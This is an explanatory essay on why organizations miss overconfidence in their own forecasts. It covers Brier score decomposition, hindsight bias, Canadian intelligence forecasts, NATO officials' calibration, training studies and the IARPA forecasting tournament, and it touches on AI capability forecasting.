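# Why organizations fail to notice overconfidence in their own forecasts, and how AI developers check theirs

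## How calibration is measured and why an organization can miss its own overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how sure forecasters say they are and how often they turn out to be right. If an analyst calls a hundred events 80% likely, about eighty should happen if she is well calibrated. If only sixty happen, she is overconfident, and anyone who plans around her forecasts will prepare too little for the cases where she is wrong. The idea applies to any organization that makes predictions, including intelligence agencies estimating the chance of a war, companies projecting next year's sales, and AI developers, who now forecast what their next models will be able to do and how dangerous those models might be.

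Psychologists have documented overconfidence in individuals for decades. A 2025 guide from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, cites a review of several hundred studies in which people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points, as when people are 70% confident but 55% correct. Most organizations, like most individuals, don't keep the records that should help them do better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, observed that intelligence agencies seldom keep an objective scorecard: their analysts avoid numerical probabilities, nobody routinely tracks what happened, and some people in the field may be nervous about what a scorecard would show.

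### The Brier score and its parts

Calibration alone is a weak test. As *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out, calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they need carry no information. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can say "30%" every morning, be perfectly calibrated, and help nobody decide about an umbrella. She lacks discrimination, which is the ability to separate the events that happen from the events that do not. (Meteorologists often call this resolution.)

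The Brier score, the usual measure of overall accuracy, reflects both qualities. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 90% forecast of something that fails to happen scores 0.81, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36. Squaring also means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says 90%.

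Grouping the forecasts by stated probability splits the score into three parts. Write N for the number of forecasts and ō for the share of all the events that happened. In each group k there are n_k forecasts at probability f_k, and a share ō_k of them come true. Then:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance = ō × (1 − ō)

Discrimination = (1/N) × Σ n_k (ō_k − ō)²

Calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n_k (f_k − ō_k)²

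The variance depends on the questions, not on the forecaster's skill. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen. Discrimination lowers the score, and it grows as the groups' success rates move further from the overall average. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the actual success rate in each group, and it raises the score.

Suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts at 90%, of which seven come true, and ten at 20%, of which two come true. Nine of the twenty events happened, so ō is 0.45.

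| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.45 × 0.55 | 0.2475 |
| Discrimination | ½ (0.70 − 0.45)² + ½ (0.20 − 0.45)² | 0.0625 |
| Calibration error | ½ (0.90 − 0.70)² + ½ (0.20 − 0.20)² | 0.0200 |
| Brier score | 0.2475 − 0.0625 + 0.0200 | 0.2050 |

All of her calibration error comes from the 90% group. Even so, she is more useful than a colleague who answers 45% to all twenty questions. He has no calibration error but also no discrimination, and he scores 0.2475. If she had said 70% wherever she said 90%, her score would have fallen to 0.185. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration after the fact but cannot improve discrimination. In that sense, overconfidence is easy to fix once somebody has found it.

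Many forecasts give a range for a quantity, such as a sales figure or a test score. The equivalent check for these forecasts is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. Ranges that a forecaster labels 80% should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

### Overconfidence and optimism

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Calibration and interval coverage test for the third. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges people say they are 90% sure of contain the truth as little as half the time.

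Optimism bias is a lean towards the outcome the forecaster wants, and it can occur without overconfidence. A manager who hopes for an early finish and always predicts one is optimistic, but she is not overconfident if her ranges are wide enough to include the real dates. Forecasters can also be overconfident without being optimistic. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' predictions about the American economy since 1968, and a Berkeley study examined 16,559 of them. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the economists were on average 53% confident but correct 23% of the time, and that when they were completely certain they were right only two-thirds of the time. The study found little sign of optimism, according to the abstract in *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology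 & Psychiatry Journal, 2024).

Forecasts about AI show why overconfidence and optimism need separate names. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters in mid-2021 expected the best AI model to score 12.7% a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The paper describes the forecast as a dramatic underestimate. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Forecasters who give ranges that are too narrow are overconfident whether they expect slow progress or fast progress. A forecast of slow progress is also optimistic only if the forecaster wants slow progress, as a safety researcher might and an investor might not.

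A forecast that lands close to the result doesn't show that the forecaster was well calibrated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of AI benchmark forecasts. The median forecast was about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 points too low on Cybench. These medians don't show whether the individual forecasters' ranges were wide enough.

### Why a short record reveals little

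A planning department whose "90% likely" events happen only 75% of the time is seriously overconfident, because its forecasts fail two and a half times as often as it says they will. If it reviews ten such forecasts, the chance that all ten came true is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, and the chance that exactly nine did is 10 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25, or about 18.8%. The department therefore has roughly a 24% chance of finding at least nine successes, and it could reasonably conclude from that record that its forecasters are sound.

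With a hundred forecasts, the chance that a department with a true rate of 75% gets at least ninety successes drops to about one in seven thousand. It will nearly always get between 66 and 83, while a department with a true rate of 90% will nearly always get between 84 and 96. But a team that makes ten such forecasts a year needs a decade to collect a hundred, and by then most of the original forecasters have probably left.

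Bad luck can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will see seven or fewer of her ten 90% events come true about 7% of the time. In the twenty-forecast example above, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated analyst an average calibration error of 0.0125, more than half of the 0.02 in the table. The apparent gain from relabelling the forecasts in the example, from 0.205 to 0.185, is therefore overstated. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the general point that a decomposition computed from an actual archive of forecasts gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve.

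Correlated questions further reduce how much evidence a forecasting record provides. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters (people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions) predicted AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave average probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These outcomes were not independent, because one general acceleration in AI was behind all four. If they had been independent, a forecaster who held those probabilities would expect all four to happen about once in 32,000 tries. The four misses are therefore better evidence than a single miss, but far less than four times as good.

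The same caution applies to individuals who score their own forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his forecasts from an expert panel and found three results inside his ranges and two outside, both because AI had progressed faster than he expected. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. Chance also complicates larger contests. In the summer 2026 season of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of AI programs by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, judged that lead too small, given the variation between questions, to show that the professionals were better.

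### Five steps, and how each can fail

To learn from its forecasts, an organization has to write each one down, determine the outcome, score the forecast, give the forecaster the score, and change something as a result. This feedback loop stops working if any step is missing.

A written forecast can't be scored if its wording is too vague. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), written for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reviews decades of old predictions. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But nobody can score a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive some time between 1972 and 1988, because its makers never said how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Words such as "likely" make a forecaster's confidence hard to score too, because readers take them to mean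 very different probabilities. In AI, even a number may not be precise enough. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that the predicted date of an AI milestone is meaningful only if the target is well defined, the measurements stay comparable over the years, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the test itself.

Someone must then find out what happened. This work is dull and comes months or years after the meeting where the forecast mattered, so it tends not to get done unless a manager assigns it to a named person. It also takes judgment when the outcome is ambiguous, as it was for about a fifth of the numerical forecasts in the Canadian intelligence unit that Mandel and Barnes studied.

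Ambiguity leaves room for selective scoring. If the department whose 90% forecasts come true 75 times in a hundred sets aside ten of its 25 failures as "unclear" or "overtaken by events", its success rate rises to 75 out of 90, or 83%, and the gap between its confidence and its results shrinks by about half. This can happen without dishonesty, because people argue harder about their failures than about their successes. Reviewing only the disasters doesn't help much either, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts should fail one time in ten. As Mandel and Barnes note, overconfidence is hard to detect from reviews of individual cases.

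Forecasters may also never see their scores. In its guide, the Behavioural Insights Team compares American weather forecasters with nine physicians who made more than 1,500 judgments about whether patients had pneumonia. When the physicians were 80% sure, they were right about 20% of the time. When the weather forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. The team attributes the difference to feedback, because weather forecasters make thousands of predictions and often learn the result within hours. Feedback probably explains much of the difference, but doctors who are afraid of missing a case of pneumonia also have a reason to lean towards diagnosing it.

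Even prompt feedback does little when nothing depends on the results. The professional economists in the Berkeley study received regular feedback but remained far too confident. One reason, according to the guide's paraphrase of Tetlock and Gardner, is that an organization that rewards confidence without accuracy will get more confident errors. The change can be small. For example, an editor who knows that the department's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time could print 75% instead.

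### What people remember having predicted

When there is no written record, people review their forecasts from memory, which tends to err in their favor. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to remember having expected it. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; published as a journal article in 1975). In 1972 they asked students at two Israeli universities to put probabilities on fifteen possible results of President Nixon's visit to either China or the Soviet Union, such as whether he would meet Mao at least once or whether the Americans and the Soviets would agree on a joint space program. Some time after the visit, they asked the students, without warning, to give the same probabilities again, reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

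For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students misremembered their original probabilities as too high more often than too low. This bias became more common with time, appearing in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, the effect was weak. The expected error was to remember the probabilities as too low, and 57% of students erred in that direction, which could easily be chance.

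By the students' own account, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance did happen. But going by the probabilities they remembered, almost nothing they had thought unlikely had happened, so the past seemed to hold few surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen, and later remembers having said 50%. She decides that she more or less saw it coming and resolves to be better prepared for 50% events, so the next 30% event catches her unprepared again. She should have learned that her information supports only weak predictions. In a 1982 passage quoted in the essay *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff wrote that people who underestimate past surprises are subjecting their hypotheses to "inordinately weak tests".

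Some students in the experiment had made no forecasts beforehand, and the researchers asked them only what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned the same way as those of the students who had made forecasts, and to much the same degree. So having once stated a number seems to give little protection unless somebody looks it up. Otherwise, many people in a review meeting will sincerely but mistakenly recall having flagged the problem. Later research also found this slant in managers' memories of their own results.

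### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning can lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If an agency warns of an attack and the government raises its defences, the attackers may call it off, and the record then shows a confident prediction of something that never happened. Suppose analysts issue a hundred warnings and correctly judge each attack to be 80% likely if nobody acts. If the government acts on half of the warnings and prevents the attack every time, the analysts will look far too confident, because only about 40 of the hundred attacks will happen.

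The same mechanism can protect bad forecasters, who may credit prevention whenever an attack they predicted does not happen. Mandel and Barnes describe a similar problem in medicine, where physicians may be overconfident but are unlikely to question their forecasts if their patients recover. They distinguish intelligence analysts from physicians because analysts do not make policy or intervene directly. However, the people who read analysts' reports do intervene, and they use the reports to decide whether to act.

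Forecasters can partly address this by stating the condition in the forecast ("80% if the government does nothing") and scoring only the cases in which the condition held. But officials act first on the warnings they find most convincing, so the remaining cases are not a representative sample. AI developers face the same problem whenever they forecast harm. If a company predicts that criminals will misuse a model, adds safeguards and then sees no misuse, either the prediction was wrong or the safeguards worked, and the company can't determine which from a count of incidents. A forecast of how the model will score on a test without the safeguards is much easier to check, though it answers a narrower question.

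### Forecasts that take a decade to settle

The accuracy of long-range forecasts is hard to measure. Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate predictions at ten years or more tend to be, but found little beyond obstacles to answering the question. The data needed to check a forecast may be missing or may measure something slightly different. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but of the two sources that researchers found for checking it, one counted only people aged 15 and over, and the other disagreed substantially with the first. Most forecasters didn't state how confident they were, so a success rate of 50% can't show whether they were well calibrated. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether the questions were hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known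 forecasting exercises ever went back to check the results, so the forecasters presumably had little reason to be careful.

Waiting for better evidence can take years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to forecast events up to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

Accuracy on short-run questions may not show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risks of catastrophe by 2100. However, only 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and many of those concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends, so they may have done little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

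Some evidence also suggests that people judge their own uncertainty less accurately as the forecast horizon lengthens. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the New York Federal Reserve, compared the uncertainty that economists stated in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the size of their actual errors. On average, the two matched for forecasts up to a year ahead but not for longer ones. The short-range result seems to conflict with the Berkeley finding of 53% confidence and 23% accuracy in the same survey, perhaps because one study counted correct answers and the other measured the size of errors. Neither study gives much reason to trust forecasts five or ten years out. Muehlhauser's employer still decided to keep making numerical long-range forecasts so that it would eventually have some of its own to score.

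## Two tests of calibration in national security

Few organizations have a stock of old numerical forecasts to score. One exception is a small Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts put a number on most of their forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. Those forecasts were accurate but somewhat too cautious. In a survey, by contrast, nearly 1,900 military officers and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners were overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time.

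### The Canadian record

Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes about foreign developments for senior readers across the government. Alan Barnes, the director of its Middle East and Africa Division, had given his analysts a set of probability terms and assigned a number to each. "Very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. The scale had nine values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10. An analyst who wrote that a country was very unlikely to start a war within six months also recorded a forecast of 10%. The numbers appeared in the internal version of the report, but the version sent to readers had only the words.

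Barnes was already checking his division's forecasts against events when he met David Mandel, a behavioral scientist at Canada's defence research agency. In the magazine Policy Options, Mandel recalled pointing out that Barnes had effectively set up a quantitative study and offering to do the statistics. Because Barnes was helping to grade his own division, two subject experts from outside it judged the outcomes. Each took a separate share of the forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 that both coded. Barnes reviewed the ratings of each forecast's difficulty and importance, so the findings based on those ratings are less independent.

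Mandel and Barnes started with every judgment in the division's reports and discarded more than half of them.

| Judgments remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| After removing explanations and "if X, then Y" forecasts | 2,315 |
| After removing forecasts too vague to carry a number ("could", "might") | 1,943 |
| After removing forecasts with ambiguous outcomes | 1,562 |
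| After removing forecasts by teams and those with missing data | 1,514 |

Of the 1,514 forecasts, excluding the few at exactly 50%, 94% were above 50% for events that happened or below 50% for events that did not. The Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Discrimination therefore offset about three-quarters of the variance, compared with about a fifth for the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's long-running study, though the two groups answered different questions.

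Senior analysts were better than junior analysts at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. In randomly chosen pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts gave the event that happened a higher probability about 95% of the time, and junior analysts did so about 91% of the time.

The remaining calibration error came mostly from underconfidence. On average, the forecasts were 7.6 percentage points too close to the middle of the scale. The typical shortfall was larger for hard forecasts than for easy ones (10.6 points against 4.4) and larger for forecasts that mattered more to policymakers (7.1 against 4.4). The gap between hard and easy forecasts is odd, because in most research people are most overconfident on hard questions. The analysts were not simply playing safe, since they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, where cautious forecasters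 would be expected to cluster.

A third of the division's unconditional forecasts were left out of the scoring, which could have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes added them back. When they coded ambiguous outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 instead of 0 or 1, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they treated every "could" and "might" as a 50% forecast, it was 0.097. Both scores are still very good.

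They then tried to correct the underconfidence with a formula that pushes each forecast f away from 50%:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

If a is 1, forecasts stay the same, and larger values move them closer to 0% or 100%. The best fit was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 60% into 71% and one of 75% into 92%. The average deviation from perfect calibration, which Mandel and Barnes define as the square root of the calibration error, fell from 12.7% to 4.2%. The Brier score would have dropped by about a fifth, to 0.060. Because an analyst can't enter 92% on a nine-value scale, Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding to the nearest permitted value, which raised the deviation only to 4.6%.

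The rounded version turns every 75% into 90%, which seems reasonable, but it also turns every 90% into 100%, and a reader who hears that something is certain has no reason to prepare for the alternative. Mandel and Barnes raise two other problems. Policymakers may already be correcting for a source they have learned is timid, in which case the forecasts would be corrected twice. And another agency can't use the 2.2 figure without studying its own forecasts first. Mandel and Barnes present the adjustment as something an agency could do in principle.

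### Easy questions, vague words and missing records

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether the analysts had done well because they made easy forecasts. They took a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, translating probability words into numbers where they could. The 2,013 forecasts they could code again showed good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. Key judgments, the authoritative conclusions that reports highlight at the start, were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts at 5% or below, or 95% or above, should have been the easiest, but they discriminated less well than the others, so easy forecasts had not inflated the analysts' record. These checks can't show how the same analysts would do on questions somebody else had chosen, which matters when comparing them with the NATO officials.

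The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were too imprecise to code. Mandel and Barnes showed that the overall record would still beat various kinds of guesswork if each of these were treated as a 50% forecast. But policymakers presumably also had trouble using forecasts that were too imprecise to score.

Even the clear forecasts may have been less accurate as readers understood them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research and found a substantial loss of accuracy if readers interpreted the probability words in their own way. The division's good scores were based on numbers in its files, which readers never saw. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies include the numbers in their reports.

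They also report that most agencies still do not track their accuracy. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) explains that reviewers in the United States grade a sample of reports every year against a list of standards, but usually leave out the one on accuracy because it is so hard to judge. Among the exceptions is a declassified review from 2016, which counted 87% of the intelligence community's predictions as accurate, against 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. Such counts can't reveal overconfidence, because they ignore the stated probabilities.

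A scorecard also covers only the events that somebody thought to forecast. Riehle describes a 1951 exercise in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments and found only three wrong. The reviewers admitted that this count was incomplete, because the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South. The Canadian scores have the same limitation. They also come from just 15 analysts covering one part of the world, and many of the 1,514 forecasts are probably correlated. The unit was probably not typical either, since its director recorded probabilities before anyone asked him to.

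### Nearly 1,900 officials answer set questions

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, wanted a broader sample. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), he surveyed 19 groups of students between 2015 and 2023 at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to take a degree at a college of this kind. About a quarter of the 1,894 participants were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most groups, more than 90% of the students took part.

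Each survey gave officials 30 to 40 statements and asked for the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most concerned present facts, so Friedman could score the answers at once and give each official personal feedback. He collected 63,130 judgments in total, about 50,000 of them as percentages.

| Chance the officials gave | Share of statements that were true |
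|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

Officials were only slightly more accurate when they were 95% confident than when they were 80% confident. When they claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups were overconfident, and military and civilian officials did about equally badly. Another 775 people, recruited through an online marketplace for casual work, took one of the same surveys and were roughly as overconfident as the officials.

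The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything. In the 90% group, 57 of every hundred answers were right and scored 0.01 each, while the other 43 were wrong and scored 0.81 each, for an average of 0.354. The statements officials thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the advantage this gave them. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

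Friedman checked whether two features of the survey had produced this result artificially. Officials normally express probabilities in words, so he had some of them answer in the terms that American intelligence agencies recommend. The statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. He also included about 2,500 forecasts, on which the officials were even more overconfident, though those questions may have been harder.

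The gap between confidence and truth in the table was 33 points at 90%, but 22 points at 10%. Pure overconfidence would make the two gaps equal, so the officials also seemed too ready to believe whatever statement they were reading. A survey with more false statements than true ones could produce the same imbalance, however. To distinguish between these explanations, Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and assigned the versions at random. Some officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two statements can't both be true, so the average answers should add up to no more than 100%. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

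That is about five points too many for each statement, roughly enough to turn two equal gaps of 27 or 28 points into gaps of 33 and 22. The bias comes from how a question is asked, so an organization can reduce it. Friedman advises analysts to divide the probability among several explanations instead of judging one on its own. A company that asks its managers only how likely a project is to finish on time should probably also ask some of them how likely it is to finish late.

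The survey's main weakness is that nothing depended on the answers. Friedman says they measure intuition, not an agency's considered judgments. He argues that intuition still matters because officials often have to decide quickly and first impressions influence later analysis. That is reasonable, but the survey can't show how much of the overconfidence would remain by the time officials made a decision.

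### Why the results point in opposite directions

One analyst drafted each Canadian forecast, the analyst's manager reviewed it, and colleagues and other officials often commented before the report went out. The officials Friedman tested answered dozens of questions alone, in one sitting. He suggests that an organization's procedures may reduce its members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect for it. But he also cites research in which group discussion made errors worse, especially when the members already agreed, so review alone may not explain the difference between the two results.

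The questions also differed. The Canadian analysts were specialists, mostly with postgraduate degrees, who wrote about their own regions and largely chose what to predict. Friedman's officials answered the questions they were given, on topics from Saudi oil exports to the number of Syrian refugees. Question difficulty affects the scores whatever the forecaster's temperament. A forecaster who is on the right side 94% of the time but often says she is 75% sure will look underconfident. As Mandel wrote in Policy Options, "It is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time." On a survey hard enough that statements rated at 80% are true 55% of the time, even a fairly modest person will look overconfident.

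Easy questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on the hard ones. Mandel and Barnes think accountability makes analysts cautious, because they have to defend their forecasts to their managers and then to sceptical readers, and they know that a mistake on an important question will have serious consequences. The extra caution on important forecasts fits this account. Mandel and Barnes add that caution may serve an agency well while its analysts get no systematic feedback, and that analysts who knew how good they were might write more plainly. The evidence is only a correlation, however, and difficulty and importance together explained about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

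A later experiment makes accountability look less decisive. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts questions about the populations of large cities. They predicted overconfidence because no manager or minister would read the answers. The analysts were overconfident when asked for ranges that they were 90% sure of. But in the same session, they were underconfident when asked whether one city was larger than another and how sure they were.

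Kelly and Mandel suggest that the analysts may have applied their professional caution because the true-or-false task resembled their daily work. But Friedman's officials also judged whether statements were true, and they were very overconfident. Perhaps the city questions were simply easier. The analysts got about 80% of them right before any training.

A small Dutch study helps separate careful writing from the other explanations. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (2025), Manger and van der Weide scored 105 forecasts from reports that trainee military analysts wrote during a four-week course. The trainees spent a week or more on each real-world question and used a standard set of analytic techniques. Their Brier score was 0.185, much worse than the Canadians' 0.074, and they were overconfident in forecasts of 50% and above. They were better at recognizing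 what would not happen than what would, a pattern that resembles the officials' readiness to believe. They also gave many events a 50% chance, and only 28% of those events happened.

Writing a careful report is therefore not enough to produce the Canadian result. The trainees lacked experience, senior reviewers and a demanding audience, and any of these could explain the difference. To separate them, researchers would have to ask the same analysts the same questions twice, once in a quick survey and once through the full process of drafting and review.

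### What training changes, and for how long

Friedman also tested a brief remedy. At the start of some surveys, he showed a random group of officials a page with a graph of earlier participants' stated probabilities against results, a description of their overconfidence, and an explanation that nearly everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. The 689 who saw the page had a better average Brier score (0.274) than the 643 who did not (0.291), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

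Both groups still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. Friedman estimates that 91% of the gain came from general caution, with the average answer moving from 28 percentage points away from 50% to 23. The officials had learned to doubt all their beliefs a little, rather than which ones to doubt, and minutes later they took a test on which general caution improved scores. Friedman says that researchers need to distinguish training that lasts from a short-lived nudge.

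The 70 Canadian analysts received much more training. Between two rounds of city questions, they took a commercial online course of three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback on each answer. One technique it taught is to imagine a choice between two bets. The first pays $1,000 if your answer is right, and the second pays $1,000 if you win a wheel spin, with a chance of winning equal to your stated confidence. If you would rather spin the wheel, you are less sure than you said. Another technique is to assume that your answer is wrong and explain why.

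After the course, the analysts still gave ranges that were too narrow, though much less so than before, and they had become even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Each error was still larger than ten points, but the two nearly cancelled out, so the fall in average overconfidence across the two tasks, from 21 points to 1, is misleading. Analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

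Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence but did not make them better judges of when to be confident. This fits the course material, which spends far more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence and has a table for interpreting scores with two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. The study had no comparison group, so practice could account for some of the change. Even so, with only one of the two tests, the researchers would have reported either a great success (using the ranges) or harm (using the true-or-false questions).

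Other experiments have had mixed results. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an early one in which people answered 35 general-knowledge questions. Half of the participants learned how they had done on the first five, which were so hard that most people were close to guessing, and those participants were less overconfident on the other thirty. Kelly and Mandel reviewed the literature and found several studies in which feedback improved calibration, a few in which it did not, and some in which people swung from overconfidence to underconfidence. Earlier researchers had also found that good calibration on one kind of task does not readily carry over to another.

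Lowering people's confidence doesn't help if they become less sure only of their correct judgments. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with 69 medical residents in which feedback made no detectable difference to overall calibration across twelve cases. Residents who received feedback were less confident in their correct diagnoses than those who didn't, and about as overconfident in their wrong ones. This comparison of correct and wrong diagnoses was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

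It is harder to say how long any improvement lasts. Friedman tested his officials in the same sitting. Half of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the course, and 87% within five days. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found that brief instruction made 43 analysts' probabilities more consistent with one another, but Mandel also tested them immediately. The best evidence of lasting gains comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence. The project gave some of its volunteers about an hour of training.

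An organization that wants to train its forecasters therefore needs to know whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chances as closer to 60% than 90%. The Canadian division's record supported nearly the opposite correction, from 75% to 90%, so his advice would have made its forecasts worse. Agencies seldom check which correction they need. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that intelligence agencies adopted many of their training methods on the word of respected insiders, without systematic tests, and that some of the methods may do harm. One Canadian intelligence organization did ask for a test of the commercial course, when it was already using the course.

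## The US intelligence forecasting tournament and prediction market

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, supported a program called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) from 2010 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project competed in it. In 2010 IARPA also helped launch a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Together, the project and the market collected more than 300,000 forecasts, but very few of them appeared in the reports that officials read.

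### How the winning team worked

In ACE, five university-based teams forecast the same geopolitical events, and IARPA scored them on the same measure. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Each team recruited its own forecasters and devised its own way of combining their answers.

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project and ran experiments inside the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests before joining. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The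 project paid them a flat sum each year, whatever their accuracy, but they could see their own Brier scores and a leaderboard of the best forecasters.

The researchers chose at random which forecasters received training and which worked in teams. The most effective training was a probability module of about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, and to average several estimates when they could find them. For a question about whether a deadly clash would occur in the South or East China Sea within four months, a forecaster would start near 20%, the rate at which such clashes had occurred before.

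Team members used a website to share news, explain their forecasts and criticize one another's. In the first year, another group worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed. This group did better than people who couldn't see others' forecasts but worse than the teams, so seeing those forecasts probably accounts for only part of the benefit of teamwork. The teams were also trained to work together, which may explain some of the rest.

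After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves the project's figures to match the usual scale.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
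|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork lowered scores more, with untrained people in teams scoring 17% lower than untrained people working alone in the first week and 38% lower in the last. Training added less for people already in teams, and in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. But some of the "untrained" forecasters had taken a different course the year before, which would make the benefit of training look smaller.

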